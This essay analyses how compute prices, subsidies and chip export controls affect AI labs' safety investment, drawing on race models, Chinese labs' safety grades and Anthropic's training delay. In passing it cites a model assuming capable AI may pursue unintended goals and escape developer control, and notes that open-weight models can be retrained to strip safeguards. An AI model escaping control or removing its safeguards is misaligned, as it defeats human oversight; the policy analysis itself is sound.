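When a lab loses compute, c is less than 1, and its odds improve only if θβ > α. This is the paper's Claim 1, that for identical labs, more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ > α/β.

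A lab that loses compute does less safety work, which makes a disaster more likely, but it also builds a less capable model, which makes a disaster less likely. The condition determines which effect is larger. An equivalent test is whether a lab's models would become safer if the lab had twice as much compute for everything. If they would, taking compute away makes them less safe.

The paper's introduction states the condition backwards. The derivation here follows the paper's formal section, which matches Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*.

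Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1, and a lab that is 90% safe (s = 9) loses half its compute. If θ is 0.5, its odds of being safe are multiplied by 0.5^0.25, or 0.84, and fall to 7.57, which makes the lab 88.3% safe. If θ is 1.5, the factor is 0.5^(−0.25), or 1.19, so the odds rise to 10.7 and the lab is 91.5% safe.

### When labs choose the split

Labs don't have to keep dividing their compute in the same way. A lab does best when one more dollar would add as much to its expected winnings in safety as in performance. For two identical labs with α and β of 0.5 and no loss from a disaster beyond the prize (d = 0), this gives

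Xs/Xp = 2/(1 + s − 2θ)

A lab puts more of its compute into safety as its odds of avoiding a disaster fall, because it then has more to gain from safety work. Improving the odds by 1% raises the chance of avoiding a disaster by about 0.1% when that chance is 90%, but by about 0.2% when it is 80%.

The table shows the effects of doubling the price of compute. Both labs start 90% safe and end up buying about half as much compute, so their total spending hardly changes.

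| Safety tax θ | Safe after the rise, same split | Safe after the rise, labs choose | Safety's share of compute before | Safety's share of compute after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 86.4% | 87.4% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 88.8% | 18% | 20% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 91.5% | 90.8% | 22% | 20% |

Letting labs choose makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. The first row, which has no safety tax, matches an earlier version of the model, *Safety and performance with competing managers*, in which safety and performance both fall as the price rises.

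Safety's share of compute moves in the opposite direction to safety itself, so the share alone is misleading. At θ = 0.5, labs cut safety compute by 46% and total compute by 51%, which raises safety's share, yet their models become more dangerous. At θ = 1.5, they cut safety compute by 53% and total compute by 49%. Safety's share falls, but the models become safer because they are less capable.

The effects are also fairly small. Doubling the price of compute raises each lab's risk of causing a disaster from 10% to 11.2% when θ is 0.5 and lowers it to 9.2% when θ is 1.5. The effects would be larger if safety or performance responded more strongly to compute.

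The price r does not appear in the rule for splitting compute, so a cap that cut both labs' compute as much as the price rise does would have the same effect on safety, although the labs would not pay the higher price. This makes the model more useful for thinking about export controls, which act more like a limit on quantity than a tax.

### How large is the safety tax?

Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ. Plenty of research shows how a model's performance improves with compute, but they found much less on how its safety does. They cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that training a language model to be helpful and training it to be harmless scale similarly as the model gets larger. Jensen and colleagues treat this as a sign that cheaper compute could sometimes improve safety. The finding is weak evidence about disasters, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test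 could still be hard to control when it works on its own.

The safety tax probably differs from one kind of harm to another. Some failures cost customers money, so a lab can charge more for a model that avoids them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which companies build products on a lab's model and bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. In that market, competition among these companies generally leads the lab to invest more in safety, whereas competition among labs reduces safety in the race models. For failures that customers notice, θ may well be low or even negative.

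θ could be well above 1 for loss of control if, as Gan (2026) assumes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a more capable model is more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend and better able to escape their control. Dearer compute might then lead to more everyday failures but a lower risk of the worst ones. Jensen and colleagues use a single θ for all dangers, so their model can't show both effects at once.

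### Cheaper compute for one lab

The other claims in the paper concern a government, or another outsider, that can offer labs different prices.

Claim 2 is that a large enough subsidy to one lab can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, provided that a disaster would harm the labs beyond the loss of the prize (d > 0). If one lab's compute becomes almost free, its rival can hardly compete. The subsidised lab then doesn't need to rush and can put its cheap compute into safety.

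A moderate subsidy to one lab can reduce safety. Unless θ is low, safety at first falls as that lab's price drops, for much the same reason as in Claim 1. Jensen adds in the summary that a small advantage can be especially dangerous, because a lab that is slightly behind may try to catch up by giving up safety.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game between individuals is only a rough guide to how companies behave, but the result supports the idea that a small lead can make the follower more reckless.

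Jensen and colleagues point out that Claim 2 also depends on the prize having a fixed size. In practice, a better model usually earns more even when no rival is close, so a lab with almost free compute would probably use some of it to build a more capable model.

Claims 3 and 4 are about which of two labs should get a modest subsidy. In the paper's examples, the subsidised lab pays half as much per unit of compute as its rival.

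| Lab that gets the subsidy | If any lab can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one that is better at producing performance (higher B) | Safer than helping its rival if θ is high enough, less safe if θ is low | Safer than helping its rival if θ is above −1 |
| The one that thinks safety is harder to achieve (believes A is lower) | No general rule | Safer than helping its rival if their beliefs differ enough |
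| The one that would lose more in a disaster (higher d) | Less safe than helping its rival if θ is low, otherwise it depends | Mostly the same, with some exceptions when θ is near zero |

The top row depends on which lab feels more pressure. When θ is low, both labs are willing to spend on safety, but helping the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to spend less on it. When θ is high, neither lab wants to spend much on safety, but a larger lead lets the stronger one spend more. "Safer" here means only safer than giving the same help to the other lab. In the paper's example with a high θ, the safest choice is to subsidise neither lab.

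The rule for cautious labs applies only in some cases. In the paper's example, one lab correctly believes that A is 10, while the other believes that it is higher and so underestimates the work needed to make a model safe. Helping the first lab is always better only if the second is wildly overconfident. If the second lab is mildly overconfident, helping it can be safer.

Subsidizing compute for the lab that fears disasters more can also backfire. Its less worried rival sacrifices safety to keep up, and the cautious lab may not be able to make up for the extra danger. If the less worried lab gets the subsidy, it has less reason to rush, and the cautious lab won't sacrifice much safety in response.

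### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they had a computer repeatedly adjust each lab's choice to the others' choices until no choice changed. They then checked each claim at many combinations of values and accepted it if it held at all of them. They acknowledge that this isn't mathematical proof, and a claim could fail at a combination they didn't try. Claim 1 is more secure than the others because, in the two-lab example above, algebra on the labs' best choices gives the same condition.

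Compute is the only input in the model. Jensen and colleagues chose it partly for simplicity and partly because a lab can adjust its stock of chips more easily than its staff. If chips became more expensive, a lab could hire more people to test models or read transcripts, but the model leaves out this option. It may therefore exaggerate the harm when θ is low. In the model that divides compute between research, safety and customers, Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute.

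The model also assumes that labs never run out of money. They can buy as much compute as they like at the going price, and they stop only when more isn't worth buying. The model therefore leaves out the main finding from other industries, that workplaces and hospitals become more dangerous when credit becomes scarce. The assumption is reasonable for a lab with as much cash as Anthropic, but if a lab depends on investors to cover its losses, a higher compute bill could force cuts that the model doesn't predict.

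The model also doesn't allow labs to leave the race. Every lab always buys at least some performance, so it remains a possible source of disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a team with no hope of winning takes no risks. If more expensive compute drove a lab out of the race, the remaining labs might slow down, and the model would not capture this benefit.

The paper studies subsidies, whereas a compute restriction makes one lab's compute more expensive. Both policies widen the gap between labs, but a restriction removes compute from the race instead of adding it. In a blog post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen looked at higher prices for one lab, using examples with α and β of 0.5 in which one lab would lose more in a disaster. Charging either lab more made a disaster more likely at θ = 0.5 and less likely at θ = 1.5, as Claim 1 would suggest.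 In both cases, charging the more cautious lab extra was safer than charging its rival extra. Jensen tentatively explains this by suggesting that the cautious lab gives up less safety in response. The result may depend on the assumption that losing labs can cause disasters too.

### Adding time

The model by Jensen and colleagues doesn't include the passage of time. Labs make one choice, one lab wins, and a disaster either happens or doesn't. People who want to limit compute often hope to gain time for safety research, which the model can't represent.

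Gan's race model does include time. Three labs start with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and work toward one that surpasses human scientists in every field. As in Gan's other model, each lab splits its compute between capability research, safety and customers, but here safety's share is fixed at 5%. The danger grows with capability and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. At full speed, the labs put half of all compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. Gan again assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, taking the figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

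In this model, safety knowledge depends on time and on the share of compute that goes to safety, but not on total compute. Losing chips therefore slows capabilities without slowing safety research. If all three labs lost half their compute and kept the same shares, Gan's equations imply that the transition would take about 22 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%.

But the labs would change how they divide their chips. They compete for a prize and get nothing in this model for serving customers, so they would move chips from customers to capability research until it reached the maximum share of 95%. They would then finish in about 18.3 months, and almost all of the benefit would disappear. Real labs earn a lot from their customers, so they wouldn't go nearly that far. Still, they can respond to a chip shortage by using fewer chips to serve customers instead of cutting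 research, which labs in the model by Jensen and colleagues can't do.

Labs in Gan's model also undo part of any improvement in safety. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66%. If a rule made every lab put 25% of its compute into safety, they would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%.

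*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily in the background, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is above it. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, both are willing to slow down without an agreement, because a disaster would end their own profits. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

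In this model, faster safety progress makes firms more likely to slow down. A compute restriction that slowed capabilities but not safety research would probably have a similar effect, because the threshold would rise faster relative to the firms' capabilities. But Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given, so their model can't show what happens if the restriction also slows safety research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models the race, makes the same assumption and lists it as a limitation.

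### The number of competitors

In most of these models, the danger rises with the number of competitors. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. If more expensive compute left fewer labs in the race, that could affect safety more than how each lab divided its chips.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the number of firms also determines whether more resources help or hurt safety. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, and divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI causes a disaster when it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or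 below a critical value.

Below that number, each firm expects to gain from building AGI, while above it, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. According to the same article, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then spend more on both safety and capabilities.

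In a race between a few labs, a compute limit could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues would expect the same harm only if the safety tax were low. It isn't clear whether the number of leading labs today is above or below the critical number, which depends on how much each firm expects to gain from winning and to lose in a disaster.

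## What have chip export controls done to safety work at Chinese labs?

Chinese AI labs do less visible safety work than the leading American ones, but there is little evidence that US chip controls are the main reason. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July conference in Shanghai, reports that several people in the Chinese industry blame the controls. No Chinese lab has published figures that could confirm this. Some labs that the controls don't restrict get equally poor safety grades, and many of the safety measures Chinese labs fail to take require no chips.

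### Four years of controls

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most labs use, repeatedly designed new chips that fell just below the limits. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

| Date | US decision | What followed |
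| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Restricts the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best AI chips | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China, which exchange data with other chips a third more slowly |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, which suits running models better than training them |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need | Beijing later presses for looser limits on this memory |
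| January 2025 | Issues a rule to limit Chinese use of chips in other countries | The next administration declines to enforce it |
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20 | Nvidia plans further chips for China |
| August 2025 | Approves the H20 in return for 15% of the proceeds | Beijing raises security concerns about the chip |

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than the Blackwell chips that remained banned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) requires that the sales not leave American customers short, that the buyer screen its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US government also takes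 25% of the revenue.

This time Beijing held up most of the sales because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. By mid-July 2026 the US government had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but a senior official told Congress that the number of chips shipped was "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing relented a little that summer to ease a shortage of training chips, as Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?*. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August, but they had to keep most of their allowances, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each, outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

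The opening didn't last. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule, effective immediately, against remote use of advanced chips. Data centers abroad that serve companies in China must now identify who is using their chips, and companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a license to buy the chips, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia said the next day it was no longer shipping H200-type chips to China, although it had sold $2.4 billion worth there in its third quarter. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen two days later but didn't settle their dispute over chips.

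### How scarce were the chips?

The controls made the best chips harder to get, but Chinese labs still got many of them. People at the Shanghai conference described AI chips from the Chinese technology company Huawei as roughly two generations behind the best international ones. The leading Chinese labs therefore trained their best models largely on Blackwell-class chips in other countries, according to Graylin and colleagues. The January 2025 rule would have limited this, but the US government did not enforce it and did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies use, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

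Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, estimate that other restricted Nvidia chips, with a total capacity of more than 1.5 gigawatts, ended up in China itself. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, but no single Chinese lab had anything like that amount. A Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents found restricted Nvidia chips in projects run by universities, regional computing centers and ventures backed by local governments. Those projects were worth over $3 billion, including buildings and plans not yet carried out, according to *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026).

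Until late 2026, Chinese labs were in roughly the situation that Jensen and colleagues modelled, in which compute is available but costs more. They had to rent chips abroad or use weaker ones, and they couldn't be sure that either source would last. The November rule may bring them closer to a hard cap on compute, depending on how strictly the US government enforces it.

The shortage also used up staff time, because engineers had to adapt models to run well on Chinese chips. Graylin counts those hours as part of the burden of the controls. A chip shortage can therefore hurt even safety work that needs little compute, if a lab moves the people who do it to chip problems.

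Chinese policy also contributed to the chip shortage. In the first half of 2026, the US government was willing to allow H200 sales to China, but the Chinese government was mostly unwilling to let the chips in. A study that attributed the whole shortage to US controls would blame them for some effects of China's industrial policy.

### Customers first

Justin Lin, who then led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, gave the clearest public account of how a Chinese lab used its chips. He told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to research on its next models, whereas at Qwen "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". Business Today's *'Stretched thin'* (2026), which reports the speech, says Lin saw a less than 20% chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough in the next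 three to five years.

This split could shrink safety research without anyone deciding to cut it. By the earlier estimate, about 4 of every 100 units of Anthropic's compute go to safety research, or 6% of its research compute. A Chinese lab could give safety the same priority, with the same 6% of research compute, but need 60 of every 100 units to serve customers. That would leave 40 for research, of which safety would get 2.4. If the lab also had half as many chips as Anthropic, its safety researchers would have the equivalent of 1.2 units, less than a third of Anthropic's 4.

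The numbers for the Chinese lab are invented, since no Chinese lab has published its own. Lin was talking about research in general and did not mention safety. But his account suggests one way scarcity could affect safety work, because safety research is part of a research budget that customer demand has already reduced.

Lin said that Qwen, when short of chips, kept serving its customers and let long-term research wait. It probably did so because a company with contracts to fulfil can't just switch off its service. In Gan's race model, labs short of chips do the opposite and take them from customers.

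Chinese labs may be short of money as well as chips. People in China pay for AI-generated video but little for chatbots and other text services, so labs increasingly rely on customers abroad, according to Graylin. DeepSeek has no conventional business model and is now partly owned by the state. Two other labs, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) and MiniMax, together raised just over $1 billion when they listed on the stock market in January 2026, while Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October. Findings from factories and hospitals that lost credit may therefore apply better to Chinese labs than to Anthropic. But when a lab is short of both cash and chips, it is difficult to tell which shortage harms its safety work.

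A shortage of chips may also encourage labs to release their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. A lab with too few chips to serve customers worldwide can let them use their own. The lab leaders who spoke to Graylin described openness as a commercial choice and did not say that the shortage had caused it. Openness affects safety because the developer can't monitor what people do with a model on their own computers, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

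### What people said in Shanghai

Several people at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference told Graylin that chip controls harm safety. They said that labs with fewer resources have less left for testing and are more likely to cut corners. They added that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more compute.

The argument is plausible and resembles what Cohn and Wardlaw found at indebted companies. But the people who made it have an obvious interest in ending the controls. The request Graylin heard most often at the conference was to remove Chinese firms from American restriction lists. He doesn't name the people who made the safety argument, and he reports no example of a lab skipping a test because it lacked chips.

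Such an example might be hard to find, because most tests use very little compute compared with training a model. A lab that can't spare the compute for them probably couldn't have trained the model. A lab that has fallen behind is more likely to rush its tests to release its next model sooner.

The argument is more convincing for the safety work that uses the most compute, such as interpretability, monitoring and research by AI agents. If the controls have reduced safety work, they have most likely reduced these kinds.

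Graylin also found that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, not a research priority of their own, which weakens the argument further. Developers already regarded the existing rules as a burden. They paid little attention to the misuse of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and almost none to the risk of people losing control of advanced AI.

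A lab that does only what the rules require would not cut safety much if chips ran short, because it would still have to pass the government's checks. If it uses 1 of its 100 units of compute on required tests and its supply falls to 80, it still uses 1 unit, and safety's share rises from 1% to 1.25%. In the terms used earlier, the elasticity of safety spending is zero. The lab also would not spend more on safety if Washington lifted the controls, since its obligations would be the same. So the people in Shanghai could be wrong that more compute would make Chinese labs safer, even if the labs are short of compute as they say.

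Chinese rules strongly influence which kinds of safety get attention. Since 2023 they have required developers of generative AI to control prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. Regulators focus mainly on this and much less on catastrophic misuse. A lab short of engineers would presumably keep its content checks and cut safety work that nobody enforces, with deeper cuts if the shortage were worse. Chen and colleagues found something similar in Chinese industry, where heavily polluting companies set aside less money for workplace safety after the government tightened its pollution rules.

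Triolo, who attended the same conference, came away more hopeful. He argues that China's safety work is spread across a growing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies, which foreigners miss when they look for a single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models, studies interpretability and other safety problems, and has built OpenCompass, which runs hundreds of tests on Chinese and foreign models. Researchers in Beijing have developed tests for risks including catastrophic harm and AI agents acting on their own.

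This network grew while the chip controls were in force, so a shortage of compute did not prevent it. Counting only companies' safety work would miss the work this network does. But outside testing can replace a company's own only if the testers have access to the models in time. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its results affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also develops models that compete with those it might judge.

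### Grades for nine companies

The most detailed comparison of safety practice across countries is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The table shows the overall scores and the scores for three of the six areas.

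| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C− |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | F |
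| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74, and the five American-owned ones average 1.78. Most of that gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other three companies outside China (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese ones, so the gap alone doesn't show that the export controls did great damage to safety work.

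The grades partly measure openness, so a company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing will do badly. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them. Answering may itself have raised their grades, since it is one of the 37 indicators and gives the reviewers more evidence. Companies that care about safety may also be more willing to answer.

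Some indicators also suit Western companies better, such as reporting under a scheme set up by the G7 group of rich democracies and signing the European Union's code of practice for AI. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing, which may have helped the panel interpret Chinese evidence. But Chinese companies could still be closer to the leaders in actual safety work than their grades suggest.

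### Could a chip shortage explain the grades?

The failing grades for xAI and Mistral show that a lab can neglect safety even when export controls don't restrict it. Both companies could buy the chips that the US government was keeping from China. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and it reports that Mistral's leaders often play down the most serious risks.

This does not prove that the controls are harmless, just as lung cancer in people who have never smoked does not prove that smoking is harmless. To find out whether the controls affect safety work, we would need to know how Z.ai or DeepSeek would behave with plenty of chips, and there's no reason to assume they would resemble xAI rather than Anthropic.

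The pattern across the six areas is more useful, because Chinese companies do badly both at safety work that uses a lot of compute and at work that uses none. If a shortage of chips were the main problem, they should do reasonably well at the second kind. Z.ai and DeepSeek got an F for governance, and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, though that area covers a company's legal structure and its protection for whistleblowers, neither of which requires chips. The Future of Life Institute also urges all three to publish a safety framework, which sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Following a framework may take compute, but writing and publishing one takes staff time, not extra chips.

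Chinese companies did best on current harms, which includes tests of how models respond to harmful requests. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C−, well ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral. This is roughly what we would expect if Chinese labs put their effort where the rules require it, since Chinese regulators watch content most closely. The institute's reviewers similarly thought that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment, and one criticised the labs' habit of leaving the gravest risks to the government as "complete passivity".

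All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities such as helping someone to build a weapon. These grades fit the claim made in Shanghai, because testing is what the labs are said to have lost. A lack of legal pressure would explain the grades equally well. Mistral also failed this area, so a lab can do badly at it without a chip shortage or Chinese regulation.

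Comparing the Chinese companies with each other doesn't support the scarcity explanation either. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and presumably has far more chips than Z.ai, a much smaller company that has trained a version of one of its models on Huawei hardware. Yet their overall scores are almost identical. The institute credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products and with some protection against threats from models used inside the company. This is weak evidence, because with only three companies, one unusually open lab is enough to hide a real effect of compute.

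Changes in grades over time don't show the effect of export controls any more clearly. Between the winter 2025 index and the summer 2026 one, Z.ai fell from D to D− and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba Cloud stayed at D−. But xAI also fell from D to F, and OpenAI from C+ to C. Four of the American-owned companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and some of them made such promises conditional on what competitors did. Competition can evidently erode safety commitments even at companies with access to the best chips.

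Lab size could also help to explain the low scores of both DeepSeek and Mistral. Some safety work, such as designing tests for dangerous abilities, takes roughly as much effort at a company with 200 staff as at one with 5,000, so a small lab has to spend a larger share of its budget to match a large one. The effect of size is hard to separate from that of chip controls, though, because the controls may be part of the reason that Chinese labs have stayed small.

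### A lab that gave up some performance

In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot made its Kimi K3.1 Pro model less capable for the sake of safety. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model was still much better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%.

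This is a clear example of a lab giving up performance for safety while under export controls. It also fits the idea that scarcity affects some kinds of safety work much more than others. Leaving material out of training lowers performance but takes very little compute, so a lab short of chips can still do it. Monitoring users would take compute for as long as the model is in use, and Moonshot could not monitor people who run the model on their own machines anyway.

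Moonshot may have had commercial motives too. Triolo notes that the release of Kimi K3 in July had added to an American debate about the dangers of Chinese open-weight models. Chinese officials were also reportedly considering limits on exporting advanced models. A lab that depends on foreign customers has good reason to look careful. Work done for that reason would still count as safety spending, but it would be caused by the threat of regulation and lost sales rather than by the number of chips Moonshot had.

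### How to separate the causes

No one can compare Chinese labs' safety spending before and after the first export controls. The controls began in October 2022, before today's market for AI chatbots existed, so there is no record of what the labs spent on safety when they could buy the best chips freely.

The later changes are more promising to study. The Korea Times reports that the remote-access rule of November 2026 exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance owns a social media business, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are mainly AI developers. If the exemption covers the larger companies' AI teams, researchers could run a difference-in-differences study, comparing the change in safety work at those companies with the change at the independent labs. If it covers only their retail and social media systems, the comparison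 would fail because both groups would have lost access.

The H200 deliveries allow a similar test of the effect of gaining chips, since ByteDance and Tencent received them in the summer of 2026 when many other companies did not. But Beijing chose who could import them, and it may have favoured companies that were already large or trusted. Researchers would need to check that safety work had followed similar trends at recipients and non-recipients before the deliveries.

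Either study would need records that no Chinese lab publishes. The most useful would be chip-hours by purpose, in the form that Dean and Larsen propose for American labs, along with the staff hours spent on safety and the number of days between the end of training and release. The records should separate tests that the law requires from work that the lab chose to do. Each explanation would then predict something different:

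| If the main cause is | A lab that gains chips should | A lab that faces a new testing rule should |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarcity | Do more safety work, mostly of kinds that need compute | Struggle to comply, or take chips from other safety work |
| Regulation | Keep safety work about the same | Do the required tests promptly |
| The lab's own priorities | Use the chips for products and new models | Do the minimum, and nothing beyond it |

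The last two rows look the same until the rules change, so a new rule would be more informative than a new shipment of chips. If Beijing required tests for dangerous abilities and labs ran them within weeks on the chips they already had, it would be hard to argue that a chip shortage had kept them from testing.

Outsiders can collect some evidence without the labs' help. Because many Chinese models are open-weight, anyone with enough computing power can download successive versions and test whether they refuse dangerous requests or behave deceptively. Such tests could show whether models became less safe after the November 2026 rule took effect, but not why, since a model might become more dangerous because it became more capable. The tests would also miss safety work that leaves no trace in the model, such as monitoring. With perhaps ten labs to study, even good data might not reveal a moderate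 effect.

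## Would it matter who is restricted, and how?

Besides denying chips to one country, governments could cap or tax every lab's compute, limit only the largest training runs, or stop labs from selling models abroad. Each option takes something different from a lab and helps different rivals. Nobody has measured how these options affect labs' safety spending, so the table gives the effects we should expect based on the economic arguments and evidence from other industries.

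| Restriction | Restricted labs | Their rivals | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls on one country | Have fewer chips and fall behind | Gain a longer lead over them | Could fall if they rush to catch up |
| Cap on every lab's compute | Have fewer chips but roughly keep their places | Face the same cap | Could rise or fall, depending on how much safety work needs chips |
| Tax on every lab's compute | Have less cash and buy fewer chips | The richest labs gain ground | Could fall at labs short of money |
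| Limit on large training runs | Keep all their chips | Smaller labs catch up | Could rise, because chips become free for other work |
| Ban on selling models abroad | Lose revenue but keep their chips | Win some of their customers | Depends on whether safety work can get the ban lifted |

### Does a lead buy time?

Supporters of chip controls say that a lab with a large enough lead can slow down, use the extra weeks for safety work and still finish first. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, calls this "burning a lead". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He also argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

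Chip controls may also leave fewer labs able to build dangerous models. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* compares the controls to limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, which reduce danger even if the countries involved never agree on anything else.

But a lab can wait only as long as its lead over its closest rival. Suppose an American lab is two months ahead of another American lab and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If chip controls extend its lead over the Chinese lab to nine months, it can still wait only two months before its American rival overtakes it. The controls give the lab more time only if the American labs also slow down together, by agreement or by law. Labs may also speed up to gain a lead, and Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

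Critics reply that chip controls leave the follower with too few resources for safety work and intensify the race. The record of Chinese labs does little to support the first claim. The second is more convincing, since both the formal models and the experiment with human players suggest that a follower close enough to catch the leader takes more risks.

Export controls may also make cooperation harder. Zilan Qian argues in an essay that Americans damage safety work with China when they present the controls as a safety measure. A country that has lost access to chips has little reason to take safety advice from the government that restricted them. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies that different organisations can handle controls and cooperation, and that some joint work on safety frameworks succeeded while the controls were in force.

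How much this matters depends on what each side expects of the other. In an example from Carlsmith, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligent AI first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have good reason to rush if you expect the other side to, but if you expect it to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so you would probably hold back too. Chip controls could make rushing more or less likely. They make the follower less able to rush, which should reassure the leader, but the follower may conclude that the leader wants to win rather than slow down.

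### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 is a rough test of whether a leading lab will use its lead for safety. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

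Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which delayed some launches. Amodei described these steps less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), when Anthropic had strong reason to impress investors.

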